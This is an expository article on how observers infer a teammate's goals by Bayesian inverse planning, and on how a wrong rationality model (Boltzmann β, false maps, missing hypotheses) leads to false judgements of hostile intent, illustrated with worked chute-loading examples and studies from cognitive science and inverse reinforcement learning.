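# How wrong assumptions about a teammate's rationality lead to false judgements of hostile intent

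## How an observer infers a teammate's goals from its actions

Goal inference is working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. People do this all day without noticing. For example, a colleague who walks towards the kitchen with an empty mug presumably wants coffee. Psychologists study the ability as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Computer scientists build versions of it into robots and software agents that have to work with people or with one another. In a team, goal inference often means deciding whether a member who hurt the group did so by mistake or on purpose.

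An observer can see a teammate's actions but not its goals. To infer the goals, the observer must assume how they produce actions, including how much the teammate knows, how far ahead it plans and how often it makes mistakes. These assumptions are the observer's rationality model. The usual model is that the teammate knows its surroundings, plans well and errs only at random. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and how the teammate really acts, and it can lead the observer to a confident but false conclusion about what the teammate wants.

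### States, actions and rewards

Most formal work on the subject describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. It also includes a reward function, which represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as a simple example. The state includes the position of the ball and the score so far, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke has a reward of −1.

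Immediate reward is a poor guide to action, since a pleasant move now can lead to a bad position later. Planners therefore work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, supposing it acts well from then on. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, write it as

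Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is a perfect planner.

### Running the planner backwards

Planning goes from a reward function to actions. Inverse planning goes the other way: the observer infers an agent's goals by asking which goals would have made its observed actions sensible. Baker and colleagues cast this as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

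P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each goal was before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be for an agent with that goal. The whole rationality model is in the likelihood, so the same actions can support a different goal if the observer assumes agents plan differently.

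To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around such a wall, participants lowered their ratings of goal B early on, apparently because a dot heading for B would have cut through the gap. When the wall had no gap, the same detour was much less informative.

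The researchers compared several versions of the theory. The best allowed the agent to change its goal along the way, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at r = 0.98. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.97. It did about as well on most trials, and the best version's advantage came from a small group of trials designed to separate the two. A version with one fixed goal did worst, at 0.83. That version could treat a detour only as noise, so the researchers got their best fit by assuming a much noisier agent. An observer whose model lacks the true explanation can still account for the behaviour by treating the agent as erratic.

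In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and it consists of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two purposes for IRL in 2000. They wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to obtain reward functions that an artificial agent could use to behave well. The problem has no unique answer. For example, a reward function of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) adds that an IRL problem is incomplete without a model of behaviour, which is the link between reward and action that the algorithm has to invert, and that even with such a model, a whole set of rewards fits.

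### Helping and hindering

A goal like "reach A" concerns only the agent and the maze. Helping and hindering concern somebody else's goal, and in 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, found a compact way to express them. They gave the social agent a reward equal to

ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action).

If the weight ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other does well, so it helps; if ρ is negative, it gains when the other does badly, so it hinders. Actions such as pushing, blocking or clearing a path follow from planning and are not written into the formula, so the observer can recognise a form of obstruction it has never seen before.

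The experiment used 24 scenarios in a maze containing a flower and a tree, with a movable boulder in half of them. A Small agent wanted one of the two objects, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. A Large agent, whose moves never failed, could push both the boulder and the Small agent. Its goal could be to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the Small agent or hinder it. The researchers stopped each video at four points, which gave 96 stimuli, and asked 20 adults to choose the Large agent's goal from those four. In one scenario the Large agent walked across both objects, which fitted several goals, and then stepped into the Small agent's path. That one step strongly shifted both the participants' judgements and the model's inferences towards hindering.

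For comparison, the team fitted a rival model on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how it changed. Across all goals, the two models matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. For telling help from hindrance, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44. The same shove can help or hinder, depending on where the other agent is trying to go. The inverse planning model also differed from people in some cases. When the Large agent nudged the Small one a single step towards a flower it had almost reached, people saw help. Under the model, the nudge was not evidence of help, because a helper could have saved effort by staying still.

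These correlations measure agreement with human judgement, not whether that judgement is right about the agent. The design also left out the hard case of a helper who hinders by mistake, because the experimenters told participants that both agents knew the whole maze, and the Large agent never fumbled. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming accurate knowledge is a simplification.

Later work extended the method to larger groups. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) had 37 people watch three hunters who could each catch a hare alone or work together to catch a more valuable stag, and asked who was cooperating with whom. People often made a judgement after a single move and changed it after a single reversal. In one scenario they recognised a team sooner than the model did, and the researchers suggest that people start from a higher prior on cooperation.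 Wu and colleagues applied a related scheme to a simulated search-and-rescue pair, where each member assigns a probability to each of several candidate reward functions for its partner. When the candidates included goals opposite to the partner's real ones, the later step of recovering the reward failed to converge.

Evidence since 2009 has made it less certain that people tell friend from foe by inverse planning, which means inferring the goals that would lead a planner to act as observed. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, trained a neural network on the positions, movements and contacts of animated shapes, with no representation of goals. The network predicted people's judgements of friendly, neutral or adversarial better than an inverse-planning model did on a standard set of videos, but worse on a set with new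 layouts and new goals. A brain-imaging study of 25 people by Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, found that each model explained activity that the other did not, so people probably use both methods.

Inverse planning remains the standard formal account of this inference. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extended it to inferring how close two people are, in six experiments with 1,554 participants. The paper's examples show how much the inference depends on the options the observer imagines the people had. Two people sharing one burrito look intimate, unless they could only afford one. AI researchers also use inverse planning. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that automatically proposes a model of an agent's mind, adjusts it and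 runs the Bayesian inference.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

All of this needs a rule for P(actions | goal), and nearly everyone uses the same one. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value):

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes a perfect optimiser. Take two actions whose Q-values differ by 1. The agent picks the worse one 27% of the time at β = 1, 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5. Costlier errors are rarer: at β = 2, an action that is worse by 3 has a probability of only 0.25%. Since β always multiplies a Q-value, it means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards, and doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling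 β.

One advantage of the Boltzmann rule is that a wasteful step only counts against the true goal, and later evidence can make up for it. An observer who assumes perfect planning would rule out the true goal for good after a single wasteful step, because a perfect planner would never have taken it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. These data required a model that tolerates imperfect choices, because no single set of preferences makes every real route optimal.

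Their solution also gave the rule a theoretical basis. Suppose the observer knows the average features of the drivers' routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes share those averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the averages. In that distribution, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and routes of equal reward are equally likely. When the planning problem has no randomness, the fitting problem is convex, so ordinary gradient methods find the best answer. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

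Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to whole routes and criticised the version that uses Q-values to apply it to one action at a time. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, the action-level version can give those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%. The two versions give the same probabilities when there is only one decision to make.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula from the psychology of limited minds. It considers an agent that settles for good enough and falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. If the observer assumes nothing else about the agent, the maximum-entropy description of its choices is again the Boltzmann rule, with exactly one β for each ε. This derivation does not rule out patterns in an agent's real shortfalls.

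*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, as alternatives to the Boltzmann rule. In these models, the agent maximises a value that includes random variation. The paper also argues that inferring human preferences accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality. The Boltzmann rule is nonetheless used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons by assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform random noise, when many departures are systematic biases that push choices the same way each time.

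### Three loads down the wrong chute

In a simple example, a teammate loads supplies into one of two chutes, left or right, and only the right chute reaches the team's depot. The teammate never sees where the supplies land. An observer watching the loading considers two hypotheses: the teammate is either cooperative or hostile. A cooperative teammate values a right load at 1 and a left load at 0, and a hostile one reverses these values. Each load is a separate decision with no later consequences, so the Q-values are simply these rewards. The observer assumes β = 2 and, before any loading, puts the probability of hostility at 1%.

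For a cooperative teammate the Boltzmann rule gives

P(left) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 1 / 8.389 = 0.119,

and for a hostile one P(left) = 0.881. A left load is therefore 7.39 times as probable from an enemy as from a friend.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the teammate is hostile divided by the probability that it is not. Zero means the two are equally likely. The observer starts at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60. Each left load adds ln(7.39) = 2, and each right load subtracts 2. One left load brings the total to −2.60, a 7% probability of hostility. A second brings it to −0.60, or 36%, and a third to 1.40, or about 80%.

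Counting teammates gives the same result. Of 100,000 teammates, 1,000 are hostile, and 683 of those would load left three times running. Of the 99,000 cooperative ones, 168 would do the same by chance. That makes 851 teammates, of whom 80% are hostile. This conclusion depends on 168 being small, and it is small only because the observer assumes that a cooperative teammate's errors are independent slips. The observer also assumes that the teammate knows which chute is which. A cooperative teammate that had the chutes mixed up would keep loading left, and it would not discover its mistake because it never sees where the supplies land.

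### What counts as hostile

An agent has hostile intent if its reward rises when the team's falls. Ullman and colleagues represent this with a negative ρ. Psychologists call the wider family of such preferences social value orientation, which *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes as a preference for certain distributions of reward between self and others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) writes an agent's utility as a weighted sum of its own reward and other agents' reward, so a hostile agent is one with a negative weight on the others' reward.

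An indifferent teammate gives the team's reward no weight. A self-interested teammate also gives it no weight, but seeks its own gain and causes harm as a side effect. An incompetent teammate gives the team's reward a positive weight but pursues it badly. These three types apply to the chute example as follows.

| Teammate | Value of right load | Value of left load | β | P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
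| Cooperative | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.119 |
| Cooperative but clumsy | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.450 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Self-interested (left chute is nearer) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Hostile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

The last two rows are identical, so as long as the chutes stay as they are, an observer can't tell the hostile teammate from the self-interested one, however many loads it watches. It could tell them apart if the depot were connected to the left chute instead and the teammate knew about the change. A hostile teammate would then move to the right chute, while a self-interested one would stay at the left because the walk is shorter.

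People also seem to find it hard to tell an obstacle from an opponent. In Malik and Isik's study, 296 of the videos showed simulated agents that had only physical goals, such as taking a ball to a landmark, and no social ones. The most common human verdict was "adversarial" for 120 of these videos and "neutral" for only 96. Some of the agents presumably did get in each other's way, so the verdicts had some basis, but none of the agents was trying to hinder another.

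A clumsy but cooperative teammate never loads left more than half the time, for any β that isn't negative, because incompetence in this model can only spread its loads more evenly between the chutes. A steady run of left loads will therefore always favour hostility over clumsiness, whatever caused it.

A false accusation is a cooperative teammate judged hostile, and a missed saboteur is a hostile teammate judged cooperative but clumsy. Both errors can happen even when the observer's model of its teammates is correct. If the observer in the chute example calls a teammate hostile whenever the probability passes 50%, then after three loads it accuses only those who sent all three left. That includes 168 of the 99,000 cooperative teammates and misses 317 of the 1,000 hostile ones. After ten loads, it falsely accuses about 3 and misses about 23. Watching for longer makes both errors rarer, provided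 that the teammates really do choose as the observer assumes.

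## What the observer concludes when no hypothesis fits the teammate

An observer whose hypotheses include the truth is unlikely to become sure of a falsehood. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that if the observer gives the true hypothesis a nonzero prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its belief in that hypothesis never falls below δ times the prior. In the chute example, the cooperative hypothesis starts at 99%. If a cooperative teammate follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, the observer has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the teammate is hostile. The exact figure is about 0.005%.

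The guarantee does not hold for a teammate that matches neither hypothesis. Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so one of them can end up far more probable than the others even if all of them are wrong.

### The least bad hypothesis wins

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis fits, the probability ends up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes the members of this set as the best approximations to the truth among the hypotheses that the prior allows.

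"Best" here means having the smallest KL divergence from the teammate's real behaviour. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the standard formula:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is how often the teammate really takes action a, q(a) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to that action, and the sum runs over all actions. The result is in nats, the same natural-logarithm units as the log-odds. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved the result for much larger families of hypotheses and showed how quickly belief gathers around the winner.

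For two hypotheses the rule takes only a few lines to derive. Each action a changes the log-odds of hostility by ln(q_hostile(a) / q_cooperative(a)). To get the average change, weight each action by how often the teammate really takes it:

average change = Σ p(a) × ln(q_hostile(a) / q_cooperative(a)) = D(p‖q_cooperative) − D(p‖q_hostile).

Over many actions, the total change is close to this average times the number of actions. The formula does not include the teammate's real goal. In the long run, the observer therefore judges a cooperative teammate to be hostile whenever the hostile hypothesis predicts its actions better than the cooperative hypothesis does.

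Suppose a cooperative teammate loads left 60% of the time, for whatever reason. The cooperative hypothesis predicts 12% and the hostile one 88%, so both are far from the true rate. Their divergences from the real behaviour are 0.65 and 0.25 nats, respectively. The log-odds of hostility therefore rise by an average of 0.40 nats per load and, starting from −4.60, pass zero after about 12 loads. After 23 loads the observer is 99% sure that the teammate is hostile, although the kind of hostile teammate it assumes would have loaded left far more often. A more trusting prior only delays this conclusion. With a prior of one in a million for hostility, the log-odds pass zero after about 35 loads.

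An observer can reach the right conclusion even when no hypothesis fits. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve to data on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. The fit still finds the right curve when the errors follow some other distribution, because the closest hypothesis is wrong only about the errors. Similarly, a cooperative teammate that loads left 30% of the time fits neither hypothesis in the chute example, but the log-odds fall by 0.8 nats per load and the observer correctly judges it cooperative. The observer's verdict is right as long as the closest hypothesis has the right goal.

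### A teammate that loads at random

A cooperative teammate that can't tell the chutes apart might toss a coin for each load. Each left load then adds 2 to the observer's log-odds and each right load subtracts 2, so the average change is zero. Both hypotheses fit the teammate equally badly, so we might expect a sensible observer to stay near its prior of 1%.

If a teammate chooses left or right with equal probability, the observer's log-odds of hostility move up and down at random, and they pass zero as soon as left loads outnumber right loads by three. The chance of this happening within 20 loads is about 50%. Once the lead reaches three, it is equally likely to finish above or below three, and it can't finish at exactly three because the lead after 20 loads is always even. The chance of reaching three is therefore twice the chance of finishing above it, which requires at least 12 left loads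 and has a probability of 25.2%. A cooperative teammate that follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 has a 0.25% chance of looking more likely hostile than not at any point, however long the observer watches.

More data makes the observer more confident without making it more accurate. After 100 loads, the observer has a 38% chance of being more than 95% sure that the teammate is hostile, and a 54% chance of putting the probability of hostility at 1% or less. It still has real doubt in the remaining 8% of cases. Berk's paper gives an example of this kind of failure, in which several hypotheses remain in the carrier and belief never settles on any distribution over them.

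*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses nearly the same case, with two hypotheses that put the chance of a "one" at 0.2 and 0.8. When the real chance is 0.5, an observer can become strongly convinced of either. The paper also shows that an observer can favour the worse hypothesis when the two fit almost equally well. If the real chance is 0.6, the 0.8 hypothesis is the better one, but it still fails to lead after 50 observations about 10% of the time. If the real chance is 0.8, making that hypothesis correct, this happens less than once in 10,000 times. The worse hypothesis is therefore much more likely to lead by chance when the model is wrong.

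The observer's predictions get worse as it grows more confident. If it had stayed at even odds, it would have predicted the coin-tosser perfectly, because the average of 0.119 and 0.881 is 0.5. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example with three hypotheses that are all equally wrong, while an even mixture of them predicts the data exactly. Bayes' rule assumes that a single hypothesis produced all the data and treats each observation as evidence about which one, rather than selecting the best mixture.

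### When the flatter prediction wins

The observer's log-odds for the coin-tosser did not drift in either direction overall because the two hypotheses made mirror-image predictions. If one hypothesis makes a sharper prediction than the other, a teammate who acts at random can look steadily more hostile.

Suppose one chute leads to the team's depot, one to a rival's depot and one to a waste heap. A cooperative teammate values loads in these chutes at 1, 0 and 0. A weakly hostile teammate values them at 0, 0.5 and 0, so it mildly prefers to supply the rival. The observer again assumes β = 2 for both.

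| Chute | P(load), cooperative | P(load), weakly hostile | P(load), random | Change in log-odds of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's depot | 0.787 | 0.212 | 0.333 | −1.31 |
| Rival's depot | 0.107 | 0.576 | 0.333 | +1.69 |
| Waste heap | 0.107 | 0.212 | 0.333 | +0.69 |

A random teammate uses each chute a third of the time, so the observer's log-odds of hostility rise by about 0.35 nats per load on average. Starting from a prior of 1%, the observer considers hostility more likely than not after about 13 loads and is 99% sure of it after 26.

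The waste heap shows why, because each load sent there doubles the observer's odds that the teammate is hostile, even though neither type wants to send supplies there. The observer expects the cooperative type to make few mistakes because it has a strong preference, and expects the weakly hostile type to spread its loads more evenly because it has little at stake. Random behaviour is perfectly even, so it is closer to the prediction for the weakly hostile type (a divergence of 0.12 nats) than to the one for the cooperative type (0.47 nats).

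The random teammate's results look more cooperative than hostile, because its loads earn an average of 0.33 by the cooperative type's values and only 0.17 by the hostile type's. This difference favours the cooperative hypothesis by 0.33 nats per load. But the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is larger for the cooperative type, which has the stronger preference, and this counts against the cooperative hypothesis by 0.69 nats per load.

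The observer can fix this by adding a third hypothesis, that the teammate loads at random. Suppose it assigns prior probabilities of 1% to this hypothesis, 1% to hostility and 98% to cooperation, and then sees 21 loads divided equally among the chutes. The probability of hostility is then about 7%, and that of random loading is 92%. Without the third hypothesis, the same loads would have raised the probability of hostility to 95%. The fix also works with two chutes. If the teammate chooses between them by tossing a coin, the random hypothesis gains 0.43 nats per load over each of the others. The fix does not help if the teammate's mistakes all go the same way, because the random hypothesis predicts those badly too.

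### Assuming the wrong β

An observer can consider the right goals and still misjudge how reliably the teammate pursues them. With two chutes, this error changes how fast the observer reaches a verdict but not which verdict it eventually reaches. Each left load adds the assumed β to the log-odds and each right load subtracts it, so the overall direction in which the log-odds move depends only on which loads are more common.

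Speed matters a lot if the observer acts on its suspicions. Suppose the teammate is clumsy, with a true β of 0.5. It then loads left 38% of the time if it is cooperative and 62% if it is hostile. The observer starts with a 1% probability that the teammate is hostile and accuses it once that probability passes 50%.

| Assumed β | Lead of left loads needed for an accusation | Share of cooperative teammates it ever accuses | Average loads before it accuses a hostile one |
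|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | less than 1 in a billion | 188 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 | 0.7% | 41 |
| 2 | 3 | 22% | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 61% | 4 |

An observer that assumes too high a β treats ordinary slips as strong evidence of hostility. At an assumed β of 5, it accuses more than a third of cooperative teammates after their first load. If it kept watching, it would eventually clear them all, since their right loads outnumber their left ones. If it expels a teammate at the first accusation, it never learns that the accusation was wrong. An observer that assumes too low a β can let a hostile teammate do damage for much longer.

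With three chutes, a wrong β can also make the final verdict wrong. Suppose a cooperative teammate has a true β of 0.3. It favours the team, sending 40% of its loads to the team's depot and 30% to each of the other chutes. An observer that assumes β = 2 expects a cooperative teammate to send 79% to the depot, so the flatter distribution predicted for a weakly hostile teammate fits better. The log-odds of hostility rise by 0.18 nats per load, pass zero after about 25 loads, and keep rising as the observer watches more. With these hypotheses, the same happens for every cooperative teammate whose true β is below 0.59. If the observer assumed the correct value of 0.3, the log-odds would drift slowly towards cooperation.

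Assuming too low a β delays the verdict in this example but does not reverse it. If the observer assumes the right value, it takes about 5 loads to judge a weakly hostile teammate with a true β of 2 more likely hostile than not. If it assumes 0.3, it takes about 57.

### Measuring β instead of assuming it

An obvious remedy is to measure how reliable the teammate is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this helps. Their simulated people moved around a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, and each colour had its own reward. The observer had to identify the rewards from 1,000 candidates, using feedback the people gave by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes, or deciding when to stop a robot.

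In a calibration phase before the main task, the observer told the simulated person the rewards, using four different sets, and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because it knew the rewards, it could find the β that best explained the person's choices. It then used this fitted β to infer unknown rewards from five new pieces of feedback. For comparison, a second observer always assumed β = 1, and a third knew the true β.

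When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Its average error was about 0.05. Overestimating β did serious harm, while underestimating it did little, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also concentrates the observer's belief on fewer rewards, so the observer becomes more certain while becoming more likely to reject the true one. The paper also claims that a perfect chooser's true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the observer assumes. This claim is less secure because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which determined the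 result in the three-chute example.

The advice to err low comes from a task in which the only possible mistake is a poor guess about someone's preferences. An observer looking for saboteurs must also count the harm they do while it decides, such as the 188 loads in the table.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Some were short-sighted, some focused on the most intense rewards, and some were optimists or pessimists who misjudged how likely good outcomes were. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred rewards does as well as acting on the true ones, and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense rewards, fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, and using an exact model of the biases cut it to 0.05.

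Fitting β brought no improvement when the teammate was optimistic. One reason is that the best β varied with the rewards, so a value measured during calibration did not carry over. Under strong optimism, every candidate reward also predicted the behaviour about equally badly, so the observer could not choose between them. β describes how often a person errs, but the observer also needs to know in which direction an optimist errs.

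The results of a small study with seven people were consistent with the simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons, where people chose almost perfectly.

Calibration requires the teammate to pursue a known goal sincerely, which a teammate under suspicion may not do. The fitted value may also not apply to more important tasks if the teammate's errors depend on the stakes.

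In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a system to learn rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and decisions to stop. In one test they generated nearly random demonstrations (β = 0.1), while the system assumed a β of 10. When it learned from demonstrations alone, its performance fell to 19% of its normal level on one grid and to 10% on another. On a third grid it kept 93%, though its normal score there was low. Some of the loss must come from the demonstrations, since nearly random behaviour reveals little to any observer. The test did not include a system that knew how noisy the demonstrations were, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the wrong assumption.

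Using all four kinds of feedback helped, but not enough. On the two grids where demonstrations alone had failed, the system kept 38% and 50% of its normal performance. It kept at least 90% when the misjudged feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops. Misjudging demonstrations did the most damage, and demonstrations are the closest of the four to what an observer sees when watching a teammate work.

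*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) explains that when the observer can adjust the size of the reward as well as its shape, a wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the reward, because β always multiplies it. The cooperative teammate with a β of 0.3 who values a depot load at 1 behaves exactly like one with a β of 2 who values it at 0.15. An observer whose list included a cooperative teammate with this weaker preference would find a perfect fit and correctly conclude that the teammate is cooperative. By a related theorem, a wrong β does not change the inferred ordering of policies. The three-chute observer went wrong because its list fixed the strength of each preference in advance.

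Rescaling does not remove all of the loss in performance. Villin and colleagues measure this loss by comparing a policy based on the inferred reward with the best policy. For modest errors in β, their bound on the loss includes a term that grows with the square of the error and that more demonstrations do not remove.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Log-odds compare hypotheses with each other, so the observer can't use them to tell whether all the hypotheses are bad. To find that out, it has to compare each hypothesis with the teammate's behaviour, for example by asking how surprising the actions would be if the hypothesis were true.

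The check works well on the coin-tosser. Suppose it has loaded ten times left and ten times right. A cooperative teammate with β = 2 would have a chance of about 3 in 100,000 of loading left ten or more times, and a hostile one would be equally unlikely to load right that often. The log-odds are back at −4.60, so Bayes' rule gives a 99% probability of cooperation, but an observer that makes the check can see that neither hypothesis is credible. It can then suspend judgement or look for a better explanation.

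In the three-chute example, the observer becomes confident that the random teammate is hostile before a check of fit can reject that hypothesis. After 21 loads divided equally among the chutes, the observer is 95% sure that the teammate is weakly hostile. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with predicted ones, easily rejects the cooperative hypothesis. If the weakly hostile hypothesis were true, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, so the test does not reject it at the usual 5% level. The observer would conclude that the evidence rules out cooperation and is consistent with hostility. The observer favours the hypothesis with the smallest misfit, and a small misfit takes a lot of data to detect.

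The result also depends on what the observer measures. A cooperative teammate might load left 12% of the time, as expected, but make all its left loads in one unbroken run. The total would look normal, and only the order would show that these were not just random slips. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives an example from biology, a statistical model of the family tree of horseflies. The method passed tests in which it had to recover the values used to simulate data from its own assumptions. But the trees that the fitted model predicted still differed in two measures of shape from those it had inferred from the real data. Tests on simulated teammates would likewise show an observer that its calculations are sound, but not that its real teammates behave like the simulated ones.

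An observer that can choose any reward has a different problem, because it can always find one that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that some reward function explains any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability gives one such function. With β = 2, a teammate that loads left 60% of the time fits perfectly if it values a left load 0.2 more than a right one. The observer would read this as mild hostility, and checking the fit would reveal no problem.

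Ghosal and colleagues also found that a model can fit behaviour without identifying the goal. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann rule could match the behaviour almost exactly, but about equally well with every reward the researchers sampled, so the fit did not reveal the true one. Even a short list of fixed hypotheses can contain a wrong one that fits perfectly. For example, a cooperative teammate with β = 2 that mistakes each chute for the other loads left 88% of the time, which is exactly what the hostile hypothesis predicts.

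## Mistaken beliefs about the world

A cooperative teammate that plans well but mistakes each chute for the other soon looks hostile to the observer. The observer's log-odds of hostility start at −4.60 and rise by about 1.5 per load on average, passing zero after about three loads. After ten loads, the odds are around 40,000 to 1 in favour of hostility.

Four situations can produce this pattern, and they need different remedies. The teammate may have a false belief about the present state of the world, such as which chute feeds the depot. It may know which chute to use but be wrong about what its actions do, so it pulls a lever to open the right-hand chute and the left-hand one opens instead. It may not know that the right-hand chute exists. Or the teammate may be correct, and the observer may have an out-of-date plan of the building.

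### A false map of the chutes

The natural fix is to add the missing explanation to the observer's list of hypotheses. Suppose the observer assigns a prior of 10% to the teammate being cooperative but having the chutes the wrong way round, keeps hostility at 1%, and assigns the remaining 89% to cooperation with a correct map. Of 100,000 teammates, 683 of the 1,000 who are hostile would load left three times in a row, as would 6,833 of the 10,000 with a false map and 151 of the 89,000 who know the chutes. After three left loads, the observer would now assign a 9% probability to hostility, down from 80% with the original list.

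All of this improvement comes from the prior. Each load is equally probable under the hostile and false-map hypotheses, so the false map remains 10 times as likely as hostility however long the observer watches. The same is true when the agent is a real saboteur, so the observer can never become more than 9.1% sure that it is hostile. If the two priors were swapped, the same loads would make the observer about 91% sure of hostility. When an added belief hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as hostility in every situation the observer sees, the actions cannot distinguish the two, and the choice between them depends on the priors.

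People may underestimate the prior probability that a teammate is mistaken when they know the truth themselves. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) asked participants to estimate where someone with a false belief about an object's location would search for it. At every age tested, participants' own knowledge of the real location biased their estimates. An observer that can see where both chutes lead could easily underestimate the chance that its teammate can't.

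Some children seem not to understand that a person can act on a false belief. Killen, Lynn Mulvey and colleagues (2011), in *The accidental transgressor*, tested 162 children aged about 3 to 7 on stories about someone who does harm by accident. Children who failed a standard test of understanding false beliefs were more likely to attribute negative intentions to that person. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the test also found it more acceptable to punish the person. These are correlations, so they can't show that the missing concept causes the blame, but we would expect the same pattern from an observer who doesn't understand false beliefs.

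A better observer sets the prior by considering what the teammate has had a chance to see. Even toddlers may do this. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed 15-month-olds a puppet bear that kept reaching for one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watched. A pair of hands then swapped the toys. When the bear came back, each rabbit opened a different box. If the rabbits had seen the swap, the toddlers preferred the rabbit that opened the box with the bear's toy. If the rabbits had been away, the toddlers preferred the rabbit that opened the toy's original box, even though it now held the other toy.

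The three experiments had 118 participants, and the researchers measured preference by which rabbit a toddler reached for or looked at. Woo and Spelke acknowledge that other findings of false-belief understanding at this age have often failed to replicate. They suggest that children track beliefs better when the beliefs bear on how one agent treats another.

### Telling the teammate which chute is right

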